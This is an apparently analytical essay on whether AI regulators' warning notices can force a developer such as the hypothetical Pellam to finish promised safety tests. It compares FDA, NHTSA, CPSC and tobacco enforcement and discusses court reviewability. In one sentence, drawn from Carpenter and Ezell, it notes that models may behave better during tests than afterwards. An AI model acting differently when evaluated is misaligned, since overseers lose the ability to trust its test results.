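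In a firmer draft, the head of enforcement writes that Pellam has broken its framework and asks it to complete the tests. He adds that the office will tell the hospitals and banks using the model that nobody outside the company has tested it. It is hard to predict whether Pellam could challenge this letter in court. The conclusion is definite and concerns Pellam's own conduct, which might satisfy the majority in *Brake Plus*. But a hospital doesn't break the law by using an undertested model, so it is under much less pressure than the car dealers were. The penalties also matter, and they depend on what counts as a violation. If the only violation was the early release, it was over before the letter arrived, so the letter can't make it a knowing violation. If each further day of sales is a new violation, Pellam's position looks more like Ipsen's.

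In the harshest draft, the director orders Pellam to finish the tests by 1 June and to take no new customers until then, with a penalty for each day it disobeys. If the statute allows such orders, this is a compliance order, and Pellam can sue as the Sacketts did. If the statute doesn't allow them, the director can't avoid review by arguing that the order was unauthorized. Judge Lin rejected such an argument because an agency could otherwise escape the courts by exceeding its powers.

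Even the mildest draft of the notice could later become open to challenge in court. Motz described a case in which fishermen could challenge the National Park Service's warning letters once its officers had relied on the letters to order the fishermen to stop fishing.

### The trade-off between force and reviewability

A regulator mostly can't write a notice that is as forceful as the harshest draft and as safe from legal challenge as the mildest, because a notice that legally compels the firm meets the legal-consequences condition for court review. In *Sackett*, the government complained that the EPA would issue fewer compliance orders if people could challenge them. The Court accepted that this might be true, but said the same would be true of any agency action open to review.

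Court review can delay a regulator even if the regulator wins. NHTSA agreed not to write to the dealers until the trial court had decided whether to block the letters. It had not written to them when the appeals court ruled in May 2026, almost three years after its letters to the distributors. A frontier developer could easily replace the model in question in that time, perhaps more than once.

The trade-off is less severe when the regulator has a strong case. The U.S. Supreme Court expected compliance orders to remain effective where there was no substantial reason to doubt their validity. Pellam could challenge an order, but it would have to explain how six days of in-house testing met a promise of four weeks of outside testing. A court challenge would be a greater risk for a regulator enforcing a vague promise or a new reading of the law.

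The regulator can also put pressure on Pellam by publishing its letter. This might worry investors or make a bank postpone a contract, but most courts would still treat the letter as non-final. The lack of licensing makes the letter even harder to challenge, because Pellam can't point to a permit that the letter puts at risk, as the Sacketts could with their order. But the letter is hard to challenge because it has no legal force, so if Pellam's investors and customers ignore it, the regulator can only sue.

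### The case for early review, and against it

The strongest complaint about non-final letters is that the firm may never get a hearing. The FDA gave the Supreme Court figures on how seldom it went on to enforcement, to reassure the justices. But when a firm is sure the agency has misread the law, rare enforcement makes it unlikely that a judge will settle the matter. Meanwhile, the letter stays online. Guggenheim noted that the FDA didn't routinely post firms' replies, and that if the agency stopped writing to a firm, the firm had almost no way to show the public that the dispute was over.

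Agencies make mistakes. In 2015, the FDA asked the snack company KIND to remove the word "healthy" from its wrappers, then dropped the objection after a long correspondence. Judge Lin found a more serious mistake in the Anthropic case. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, feared that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access or change models once the department has deployed them. Judge Lin concluded that the company could readily have cleared this up if asked. She also held that the department had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without notice or a chance to respond. The case supports warning notices as much as early review, since a warning notice is meant to let the firm answer before the government acts.

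The case against early review is that agencies would write fewer letters. Motz warned that early review would "muzzle" informal communication and lead staff to withhold helpful comments. Some firms would then not hear of a problem until the agency sued them. A regulator that expected a lawsuit over every notice might also wait until its evidence was complete, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

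Evidence is a particular problem in AI because the developer holds most of it. Regulatory Oversight noted that early suits can appeal to companies because the agency has to defend its decision on the record it had at the time. In Pellam's case, that record might consist of one former employee's account and a published framework. A court that struck down the notice as poorly supported would be penalising the regulator for seeking information it did not yet have.

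The case against early review is much stronger when the regulator is really waiting for the firm's answer than when officials have made up their minds and prefer not to defend their conclusion, as the fireworks importer suspected. Courts can distinguish these situations fairly well by asking whether the agency has finished deciding, but that test works badly when the agency never finishes.

### Notices from state officials

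The test in *Bennett v. Spear* applies to claims under the APA, which covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't govern notices from the state officials who enforce California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Pellam could still bring a constitutional claim in federal court, for instance that official pressure violated free-speech protections. Otherwise it would need a remedy under state law.

In New York, the main way to challenge an agency's decision in court is Article 78 of the state's civil practice rules, which also excludes challenges to non-final decisions. The state's highest court explained the test for finality in *Best Payphones* (2005). The agency must have reached a definitive position that causes actual, concrete injury, and neither further agency action nor the company's own steps can prevent or significantly reduce that injury. A lost contract might count as a concrete injury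 even if it isn't a legal consequence under the federal test, so Kobes's objection could be weaker in New York. But if Pellam could remove the problem by answering the letter, its suit would probably fail.

California has no single equivalent. Administrative mandamus applies to final decisions made after a legally required hearing, so it would not cover an ordinary warning notice. A company can instead ask a court to declare what the law requires. California's Supreme Court held in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Commission* (1982) that the dispute must be concrete enough to decide and that the court should consider the hardship of waiting. Pellam might meet that standard if the state had taken a firm position on the company's framework and a large customer was about to leave.

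A state attorney general can only sue when a developer breaks its framework, so a warning letter from that office is much like a demand from a potential plaintiff, and a judge would probably find no decision to review. Notices from New York's registration office may be easier to challenge. If the office told a developer that its disclosure statement was overdue and that daily penalties were already accruing, the developer could more plausibly claim that the office had taken a definitive position and that it had suffered a concrete injury.

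The problem in *Ipsen* could also arise in California. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Once the attorney general had written to Pellam about the six days, the company would struggle to rely on that exemption if it kept telling customers that it had followed its framework. The letter would therefore make repeating that claim much riskier, even though it would contain no order.

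## Whether a warning letter needs approval powers behind it

If a notice has no legal force, a developer needs some other reason to act on it. Drug companies have one, since they will need the FDA's permission to sell their next product. If that is why they act on its warning letters, an AI regulator without licensing powers could send identical letters and still get very little compliance.

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

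1. Firms act on an advisory letter because of what the regulator can do next.
2. What the FDA can do next depends on its control of entry to the market.
3. AI regulators don't control entry to the market.

The conclusion that a warning notice would be weak in AI also depends on the unexamined assumption that an AI regulator couldn't threaten a developer with anything else as serious.

### Responsive regulation

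The best-known theory in favour of premise 1 comes from Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they drew enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base by explaining the rules and trying to persuade the firm to follow them. If that fails, it moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and at the top it can seek criminal penalties or revoke the firm's licence. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020) stresses that the soft steps are likely to work as long as the regulator is able and willing to use the hardest one.

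Ayres and Braithwaite compared the approach to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first, punishing a partner who cheats and forgiving one who stops. In his 1990 article *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argued that it fits two rival accounts of why firms obey the law. A calculating firm will notice the threat, and a firm that wants to obey the law gets a chance to put things right before anyone punishes it. He thought regulators could use mild persuasion if they also had severe penalties and "a hierarchy of lesser sanctions" available.

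The lesser sanctions matter because firms may not believe a drastic threat. If an AI office could only shut down a model that millions of people use, Pellam might reasonably doubt that the office would do so because three weeks of tests were missing. Pellam would more readily believe the threat of a $1 million fine, but it could also absorb the fine much more easily than a shutdown.

Suppose that correcting the problem costs a firm C. If the firm ignores the letter, it loses M through customers, investors and private lawsuits, and with probability p the regulator also imposes a sanction costing S. A firm that cares only about money will correct the problem when C < pS + M. Premise 1 is the claim that pS matters more than M.

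Suppose the regulator asks Pellam to suspend its new model for four weeks while outside testers finish, and offers to drop the case if it does. If the model brings in a tenth of Pellam's $500 million in annual sales, the suspension costs about $3.8 million. Even if Pellam were certain to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million for refusing, it would still save about $2.8 million by refusing, unless M made up the difference.

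For the FDA, p is the risk to a firm that ignores its warning letter. The figures the agency gave the Supreme Court for 2011 show 31 seizures or injunctions, fewer than two for every hundred letters. If nine in ten firms complied, those 31 cases would amount to almost a fifth of the firms that didn't. The same figures are also consistent with firms complying for other reasons and the FDA hardly ever needing to sue.

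The *Responsive Regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website lists research that he regards as evidence for the approach, including a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues. They found the most consistent effects where regulators combined several measures. This partly supports the pyramid, but it doesn't show which measure has to be at the top. Revoking a licence is the classic example, but a large daily penalty or an injunction might work just as well. The theory therefore supports premise 1 but not the conclusion that an AI regulator needs licensing.

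### What investors do after a letter

The rival explanation is that companies comply mainly because of how others react to the letter. Publishing it may frighten customers and investors or attract lawsuits, in which case the regulator needs little power of its own.

Tipton, Bharadwaj and Robertson (2009), in *Regulatory Exposure of Deceptive Marketing and Its Impact on Firm Value*, studied 170 letters in which the FDA had accused listed drug companies of misleading marketing. The letters imposed no fines and did not require corrective advertising. The researchers estimated how each company's shares would have moved without the letter, and compared this with how they moved on the day the FDA posted it and the next trading day. On average, the shares did 1 percent worse than expected, a loss of $86 million for the median firm. By comparison, California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework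 is $1 million.

Returns varied considerably around the average. Shares fell further when a company had left out serious risks, exaggerated what a drug could do or aimed the marketing at patients instead of doctors. Claims to be better than a rival drug had no significant effect. For brands with a large market share, the seriousness of the violation and its audience explained over 40 percent of the variation in returns, but for small brands they explained almost none. Some companies gained value, including Pfizer, which rose by $4 million after a 2004 letter about missing risk information on the website for its allergy drug Zyrtec. Tipton and her co-authors worried that letters about the milder violations might encourage misleading marketing.

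The study did not measure whether the companies withdrew their advertisements, so the fall in share prices doesn't show that they corrected anything. The timing also weakens the rival explanation. Most of the loss came within two days of publication, before investors could know how the company would respond to the letter. The researchers found no significant movement over the following five, twenty or hundred days, so there is no sign that companies recovered the loss by correcting the problem. If a firm loses the money whether or not it complies, the loss gives it little reason to comply once it has received a letter, though it does have a reason to avoid getting one.

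The study also can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the FDA's powers, because every company in it needed the agency's approval for new drugs. Tipton and her co-authors attributed the losses to lower sales, less effective marketing and lawsuits. They had interviewed six senior financial analysts, who described cutting their revenue forecasts after safety problems. But some investors may have expected a more difficult relationship with the FDA. A similar study of letters from an agency without approval powers would be much more informative for AI.

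Other evidence also suggests that warning letters hurt the companies that receive them. Lawyers for drug manufacturers complained at an industry meeting about the "collateral damage" the letters cause, according to Citeline's *US FDA Urged To Rethink Warning Letters To Avoid ‘Collateral Damage’*. Hybrid Pharma blamed its letters in court for orders that Yale had cancelled. Both the lawyers and the company had an interest in making the damage sound large.

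Pellam's customers would probably react less strongly than patients do. Someone who learns that an arthritis drug may cause heart attacks has a personal reason to stop taking it. A bank that learns that Pellam skipped a bioweapons test is in no more danger than anyone else, and the model still works. Lawsuits may not help much either. The FDA sent Merck letters about promotions for its arthritis drug Vioxx that left out the drug's heart risks, and Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to people who blamed Vioxx for their injuries. Pellam's customers have no such injuries to sue over. If Pellam is privately owned, it also has no daily share price to worry about.

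Publicity can cost a firm more than many fines, but there is little evidence that it leads firms to correct violations. Premise 1 is probably true of firms that would lose a lot of money by complying, and matters less for firms that can comply cheaply and want to avoid embarrassment.

### Which of the FDA's sanctions depend on approval

Ong and White, in *Under the Watchful Eye of the FDA*, an article on a medical insurer's website, warn companies that a poor reply to a warning letter can lead to seized products, civil penalties and delays in approval. These threats differ in kind, so the table sorts the FDA's main options by whether they depend on gatekeeping, meaning control over what enters the market.

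| Sanction | What happens | Does it depend on gatekeeping? |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld approval | The FDA delays or refuses a product the firm wants to launch | Yes |
| Unacceptable facility rating | The FDA can refuse applications for products made at that factory | Yes |
| Refused imports | Officials stop the goods at the border | Yes, even for foods that need no approval |
| Seizure | A court has the goods taken into custody | No |
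| Injunction | A court orders the firm to stop or change what it does | No |
| Prosecution | The government seeks a criminal conviction | No |

Premise 2 is therefore too strong, since half of these sanctions would survive if the FDA lost its power to approve products. But the surviving half is harder to use. When the FDA withholds an approval, the product stays off the market until the agency is satisfied, so delay hurts the firm. When the agency wants a seizure or an injunction, the firm can profit from delay, because the product usually stays on sale while officials gather evidence, persuade the Justice Department and go to court.

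Approval rules also create violations that courts can punish. The FDA could threaten WHOOP with seizure without showing that its blood pressure readings were wrong, because selling a medical device without authorisation is illegal. A law requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks gives an AI regulator the same benefit, since the regulator has to prove only that a developer did not follow its framework.

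The strongest form of gatekeeping is control over products a firm hasn't launched yet. The AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies, concluded from its study of the FDA that the agency has the most influence just before a drug reaches the market and considerably less afterwards. It considered the power to refuse future products a strong deterrent, because drug companies generally have to return for approval of new drugs.

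This deterrent wasn't enough to make WHOOP withdraw its feature, and it has limits even for large drug companies, which depend more on the FDA. In September 2025, the FDA published letters accusing several of them, including Eli Lilly, Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb, of breaking its marketing rules. It has kept sending such letters. Fierce Pharma's *FDA seeks legislative teeth to bite back against misleading DTC drug ads* reports that the agency also asked Congress for new powers over misleading advertisements in its 2027 budget proposal. Agencies often ask for more power than they need, but the FDA apparently doesn't think that deciding whether these companies can sell their next drugs gives it enough control over their advertising.

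### Recalls the FDA can order, and recalls it must request

Recall is a good test of premise 2 because the FDA's power to order one doesn't follow its power to approve products. The recall chapter of the FDA's procedures manual, dated July 2021, lists the products for which it can order a recall:

- food other than infant formula, which has its own rules requiring the manufacturer to recall
- medical devices
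- tobacco products
- controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers
- biological products, such as vaccines
- human cells and tissue for transplant.

Congress gave the FDA power to order recalls of cosmetics in 2022. Unless a drug is a controlled substance or a biological product, however, the agency can normally only ask the company to recall it, although a company that has settled a court case with the FDA may have agreed to obey recall orders. The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval, but this is slower and the company has a right to a hearing. The agency therefore has strict control over which drugs enter the market but little formal power to order a bad batch off the shelves. Most food can be sold without FDA approval, but the agency can order it recalled.

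An FDA request for a recall can still be forceful. A senior official has to approve it, and by then the agency generally has enough evidence for a seizure, an injunction or another regulatory action. Staff prepare two public statements in advance, one in case the company agrees to the recall and one in case it refuses. The FDA relies here on publicity and the courts, and an AI regulator could use both without a licensing regime.

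In an earlier budget request, the FDA nevertheless asked Congress to extend its mandatory recall power to all human and animal drugs. A House bill introduced on 18 March 2026, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, would apply the agency's powers over controlled substances to every drug. *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) lists 27 legislative requests, none of them on general drug recalls. One would let the FDA impose fines and remove products if companies fail to report where their active ingredients come from.

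Copying the FDA's recall power might not help much with Pellam. The FDA can order a recall of a medical device only if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. For tobacco, the harm also has to come from a defect that tobacco products don't ordinarily have. Pellam skipped the tests that would have shown whether its model was dangerous, so the regulator would have no results to meet such a standard with. A recall rule for AI would have to allow the regulator to suspend a model for a skipped test alone, which is much more demanding than the rule the FDA applies to most products.

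### What approval adds, and where AI fits it badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether it may go further. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell think the two parts strengthen each other. Firms follow the agency's testing rules because they need results it will accept. They also test more than they would by choice, since the regulator probably wants more evidence than they do before a launch.

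Their account explains why even a rich drug company wants a good reputation with the FDA. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so the company's future depends on a steady supply of approvals. A regulator that trusts the company may approve its drugs sooner, so a warning letter about one product may delay the approval of another. The same incentive could work well in AI, where developers replace their best models much more often than drug companies replace their best drugs.

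In the same paper, Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31 percent) and submitted another eight studies for review. Some of the others may have been on schedule. But the companies had every reason to please the FDA, and many had still not finished the work once their drugs were on sale. A broken promise to test looks a lot like Pellam's violation, and the prospect of future approvals did not reliably prevent it.

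Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approving AI models exist yet. The FDA can identify a drug by its molecule, but a regulator would struggle to define what counts as one AI model, and thieves could steal a model before it was approved. Doctors have decades of statistics on how drugs damage the liver, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Models may also behave better during tests than afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell see the main obstacles as enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of established signs that a model poses a catastrophic risk.

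These problems are less serious for a warning notice. To write to Pellam, the regulator only has to compare the company's tests with its promise, not decide whether the model is safe or how likely a catastrophe is. Finding out what happened is still difficult, a problem bank supervisors solve with staff. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of bank examiners in US government agencies at more than 60,000 in 2022.

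Approval powers may also come later. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but gave it no veto over new ones. Premarket review followed in the 1930s, after several crises and advances in testing. An AI regulator could likewise start with notices and removal powers and learn which tests are worth requiring. But Carpenter and Ezell caution that the worst AI risks may leave no chance to learn from a first mistake.

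### What three proposals for AI would do for a notice

In *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argued for borrowing from the FDA. They proposed approval gates for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, and wanted developers to have to prove safety. Under their scheme, a notice to Pellam would be powerful for the reason Carpenter and Ezell give, because the same regulator would later decide on Pellam's next model. But the regulator might not need to send the notice, since the untested model should already have been denied approval.

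The AI Now Institute also likes the idea of making companies prove their products work before selling them, but it thinks the FDA's approach suits particular uses of AI better than foundation models. A regulator can test a program that reads chest X-rays against a clear medical standard, but it can't test a general-purpose model that way because nobody knows everything people will use it for. The institute suggests looking to financial or emissions regulation for foundation models, and requiring clear documentation of them in any case. Under this approach, a seller of medical software might take a notice as seriously as a drug company does, but Pellam would not. The documentation would still help the regulator write Pellam a better notice, since the regulator could cite the company's own test records.

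Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating AI companies instead of models, proposed a system less like the FDA's in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models.

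Under Ball's scheme, Pellam's certifier could send the warning notice, and Pellam would have a good reason to act on it if the certifier could withdraw Pellam's protection from lawsuits. A developer that expects expensive lawsuits might worry more about losing that protection than about a $1 million fine. The threat would not work if Pellam expected to win the lawsuits anyway. It would also fail if Pellam could move to a more lenient certifier, so the government would have to supervise the certifiers closely.

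Ball's proposal would give a private body something valuable to withhold without giving anyone control over market entry. So even if premise 3 is true, it doesn't determine how weak a notice has to be. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what each AI regulator's statute lets it do to a developer that doesn't comply.

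## Warning letters for products sold without prior approval

American companies can sell dietary supplements, cars and most household goods without government approval, but regulators still send them warning notices. These companies don't seem to mostly ignore the notices, and e-cigarette sellers, who do need approval, don't seem to mostly comply. This is evidence against the idea that notices work only when regulators have approval powers, but it is patchy, and researchers measured something different in each industry.

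### Dietary supplements

US law has treated supplements as a category of food since 1994. They therefore don't have to pass the safety and effectiveness tests required for drugs, as *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* explains. The FDA must establish that a supplement is adulterated or misbranded before removing it from the market, as the agency noted when it warned 14 companies about a stimulant called DMBA (FDA, 2015).

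In 2022, Pieter Cohen of Harvard Medical School and three researchers at the University of Mississippi published a follow-up study of similar letters in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Carome (2022) summarised it in *Outrage of the Month* for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The FDA had written to 18 companies about 31 products, each containing one of three prohibited stimulants. It sent the letters in 2015, 2016 or 2019, depending on the stimulant.

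In January 2022, Cohen's team searched online for recalls and for products still on sale, then bought and analysed one bottle of each product they found, according to NutraIngredients' *Study finds supplements with dodgy ingredients still for sale* (2022). Companies had recalled one of the 31 products. Nine were still for sale, on average six years after the letter, and five of those nine contained at least one prohibited stimulant. Some makers had replaced the stimulant named in the letter with a different prohibited one. Four of the nine labels listed an illegal ingredient, so the FDA could have identified those products without laboratory tests.

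On a more generous reading, only 16 percent of the 31 products were demonstrably still illegal, because 22 were gone and four more had apparently dropped the stimulants. But the letters may not have caused this, since many supplements disappear over six years anyway, and a company can sell the same powder under a new name. The study had no comparison group of similar products whose makers got no letter. The near absence of recalls is harder to excuse, because it meant that almost nothing was done about bottles the companies had already shipped.

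Cohen and his colleagues suggested that the FDA follow its letters by testing the products and ordering recalls of any that are still adulterated. Megan Olsen, general counsel of a supplement trade group, told NutraIngredients that warning letters resemble speeding tickets, which work only if the consequences are serious enough and most people want to obey. In the earlier inequality, C is larger than pS + M for some of these companies.

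Newer studies have tested supplements without following up on warning letters. *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties*, from July 2023, reports prohibited ingredients in 12 percent of a small sample of sports supplements. One was octodrine (also called DMHA), a stimulant the FDA had warned companies about in 2019. It turned up again in *Label Accuracy and Quality of Select Weight-Loss Dietary Supplements*, a December 2024 study of products sold on or near military bases. Octodrine evidently stayed on the market, but these studies don't show whether the companies selling it had ever received a letter.

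The FDA had much more success with the stimulant DMAA. It began sending warning letters in 2012, and most of the companies that received them no longer distribute DMAA products, according to FDA's *DMAA in Products Marketed as Dietary Supplements*. USPlabs, the Texas company that made OxyElite Pro and Jack3d, at first refused to comply. In 2013 the FDA used its own authority to detain both products so that the stock could not be moved. USPlabs then destroyed goods worth more than $8 million at retail and agreed to stop using DMAA. At least ten other manufacturers also agreed to stop, according to the Department of Justice, and the retailer GNC agreed to destroy its stock after the government sued to seize products held at three warehouses.

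This is useful evidence because USPlabs needed no approval for either product, before or after the detention. The company changed its mind once the FDA had detained its goods.

Since 2011, the FDA has had the power to order food recalls, including recalls of supplements. The agency first sends the company a letter offering it the chance to recall the product voluntarily. USPlabs received such a letter about OxyElite Pro in fiscal year 2014, after dozens of cases of acute liver failure and hepatitis. Food Safety News' *FDA Exercised FSMA Recall Authority for OxyElite Pro Dietary Supplements* reports that this was only the second time the agency had used the power. In fiscal year 2018, the FDA ordered one food recall. As many as 100,000 supplement products are on the market, according to Food Safety Magazine, so a company with an ordinary warning letter has little reason to expect a recall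 order.

### Cars

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA, the agency that wrote to Brake Plus, doesn't approve models before sale. It can investigate cars already on the road and order a recall if they violate a standard or have a safety defect. It seldom has to make even a formal request, because carmakers typically agree to recalls voluntarily, as NDTV reported in January 2021.

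That month, NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla a recall request letter covering about 158,000 Model S and Model X cars. Their touchscreens relied on a memory chip that lasted about 3,000 write-and-erase cycles. At 1.4 cycles a day, it would wear out in five to six years. The screen would then go black, and the driver would lose the rear-view camera, the controls for defogging the windscreen and possibly some warning sounds. The failure rate among the older Model S cars had already reached 14 to 17 percent, and Tesla confirmed that every chip would eventually fail.

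Tesla had already sent the cars software updates to reduce the problem. NHTSA tentatively found that the updates did not fix enough of the problem and could not replace the formal recall that the law requires for a safety defect.

The letter was as tentative as an FDA warning letter. NHTSA stated that it was neither an initial nor a final decision, nor a recall order. But Tesla had to answer within two weeks or risk civil penalties, and it had to explain fully if it refused the recall. NHTSA could then publish an initial decision that the cars were defective and schedule a public meeting. After that, it could try to force a recall through the courts, as The Drive's *NHTSA Asks Tesla to Recall Roughly 158,000 Model S and Model X* explained. A regulator can evidently compel a firm to reply, which the FDA's warning letters don't do, without compelling it to correct anything.

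Tesla (2021) replied on the last day. It denied that the cars had a defect, said that nobody had been hurt, and argued that the chips lasted as long as the industry would expect. It still agreed to the recall, offering to repair the hardware for free and to file a formal recall report for the software updates, which more than 88 percent of the cars had already installed. Tesla said it wanted to end the investigation, along with inquiries in other markets, and give customers a better experience.

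So NHTSA obtained a correction from Tesla even though Tesla thought it was in the right, whereas the FDA had much more trouble obtaining one from WHOOP. But giving way may have cost Tesla fairly little, since it had recently begun a warranty programme for the same part. We also can't tell from this case how often recall requests succeed.

NHTSA's access to information probably mattered as much as its recall power. The agency investigated for almost seven months before it sent the letter. Tesla supplied more than 52,000 complaints, field reports and repair claims, in which NHTSA identified 12,588 separate incidents. By then, Tesla was mainly disputing how to interpret its own data.

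The software updates are the closest parallel to AI, because a developer that changes a hosted model may also prefer not to call the change a safety fix. The recall report put Tesla's updates on the official record. If a regulator accepted an unannounced fix from Pellam and the company later reversed it, the regulator would have no such record.

### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of kinds of household goods but has no power to approve them before sale. Instead, manufacturers and importers certify that their products meet the rules. CPSC's *The Regulated Products Handbook* (2013) explains that for children's products, the certificate must rest on tests by an accredited outside laboratory that the commission has accepted, and the manufacturer must have it before distributing the product. A similar rule for AI would have made Pellam's outside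 tests a legal condition of release without creating a licensing regime.

When staff find a violation, they send what the commission now calls a notice of violation. They identify the product and the rule, describe the possible penalties and ask for a correction. CPSC's *Violations* lists three levels of correction:

- change future production
- also stop selling the existing product
- also recall products already sold.

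The firm can send evidence that the staff are wrong or ask to meet them. If it still refuses, the staff can ask the commissioners to approve an administrative complaint, an injunction or a seizure. The staff can't order a recall themselves, which is partly why Jake's Fireworks couldn't challenge the staff's notices in court. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the commission generally has to hold a hearing before it orders a recall, and the firm can then challenge the order in court. The commission therefore usually tries to negotiate first.

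Since 2021, the maximum penalty for knowing violations has been $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance*. But many violations are cheap to correct. Foley & Lardner's *You've Received a Notice of Violation from the CPSC* reports that from 2016 to 2019, 26 percent of violations concerned tracking labels and 11 percent concerned certificates from outside laboratories. A firm can fix such problems in its next batch without redesigning the product, although a missing certificate sometimes means the product was never tested.

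There is no good figure for how many firms correct a problem after a notice. For several years, the commission's public list of violations included only those the firm had confirmed and corrected, so no one could calculate a success rate from it.

Recall requests give a rough idea of how often companies cooperate when the commission has no approval to withhold. Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, counted 422 recalls that year and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in the commission's safety warnings had cooperated. About 78 percent therefore agreed. Nearly half of the recalls involved violations of federal rules, and the rest involved other hazards. A company that agrees to a recall may still recover few of the products, so the share of problems actually corrected is probably lower.

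The companies that don't cooperate are often hard to reach. In March 2026, the commission told people to stop using a brand of heated insoles whose batteries could overheat, because the Chinese manufacturer had not responded. It issued a similar warning about power strips from a retailer whose location Product Safety Letter gave as "unspecified". But being easy to find doesn't guarantee cooperation, since a furniture seller in Denver refused to recall dressers that could tip over.

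### E-cigarettes

A company needs the FDA's authorisation before it can legally sell an e-cigarette. The agency had authorised only 45 when it compiled its *Advisory and Enforcement Actions Against Industry for Unauthorized Tobacco Products*. *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that more than 6,000 e-cigarette products were available in June 2024, most of them unauthorised.

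The FDA has sent more than 800 warning letters to firms that make, sell or distribute unauthorised tobacco products, and more than 1,000 to retailers. It has also sought penalties from 96 manufacturers and 192 retailers, and the Justice Department has filed eight suits seeking injunctions.

The maximum penalty for a single violation is $21,903. If 800 letters led to 96 penalty cases, a manufacturer that ignored its letter and assumed an average risk of a penalty would expect to pay about $2,600. This estimate is crude, because the firms that complied faced no penalty and the FDA can seek more for intentional violations. Even if the real figure were several times higher, it might well be less than the profit from a popular product.

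For years, online sellers faced even less risk of enforcement. From 2010 to 2020, a contractor flagged 16,000 tobacco websites for the FDA to review, and the agency sent letters to 899 online retailers, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Approach to Overseeing Online Tobacco Retailers Needs Improvement* (2022). The inspector general found that the FDA "took no enforcement actions" against those retailers, the tobacco news site halfwheel reported. The first injunction suits over unauthorised e-cigarettes came in October 2022.

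Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues (2024), in *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing*, checked what retailers did after the FDA sent them warning letters in 2020 and 2021. The retailers had between three and eighteen months to comply before the check. Of the 57 whose letters named a website, ten had closed or locked the site. Among the other 47, 20 still listed a product that the FDA had told them to stop selling and 13 no longer did. The researchers couldn't tell for the remaining 14, some of which had posted photographs with blurred or hidden labels.

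An earlier study of letters from 2018 found that only 16.8 percent of online retailers failed to correct their violations. Apollonio and her co-authors presented the difference as a change since the start of the pandemic, but the type of violation had also changed. Nearly all the 2018 cases involved marketing or selling e-cigarettes to minors, while 83 percent of the later letters concerned products that nobody could legally sell. A shop can correct the first kind of violation by adding an age check, but to correct the second it has to stop selling the product. The lost sales could explain much of the difference.

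More recent enforcement has been heavier but uneven. In October 2024, federal agencies seized three million e-cigarettes worth about $76 million at retail. GAO counted 88 enforcement actions by the Justice Department in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, but 50 of them only added sellers to a list of businesses breaking the rules on remote sales. GAO examined the department's work and did not measure how many sellers stopped after a warning letter.

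Requiring approval adds little force to these letters when a seller never expects to get it. Unlike a drug company with more products to launch, a maker of fruit-flavoured disposable e-cigarettes may see no realistic prospect of even one approval. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration Needs To Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application* reports that the FDA also missed its 180-day deadline for reviewing applications.

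In May 2026, the FDA announced that it would not prioritise enforcement against certain unauthorised products whose applications were still under review. The Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre had not expected this. Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026) reported that health groups sued in July, arguing that the policy could let thousands of products stay on sale indefinitely. An approval requirement does little to back up a warning letter if the agency has announced that it won't enforce the requirement.

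### Comparing the four industries

| Feature | Supplements | Cars | Consumer products | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | No | No | No, but outside tests for children's products | Yes |
| Power to order recalls | Yes, seldom used | Yes, after a public process | Yes, generally after a hearing | Yes, for unusual and serious harms |
| Number of firms | Many, often small | Few, mostly large | Many, of all sizes | Many, often small |
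| Ease of inspection | Anyone can buy and test a bottle | The maker must supply its data | Staff can buy and test products | Websites are easy to check, sellers harder to trace |
| Cost of complying | Reformulate or withdraw the product | Repair the cars | From a new label to a full recall | Withdraw the product |
| Result after a notice or request | 5 of 31 products still had prohibited stimulants | Tesla agreed to the recall | About 78 percent agreed to recalls | 20 of 47 retailers with active sites still listed a named product |

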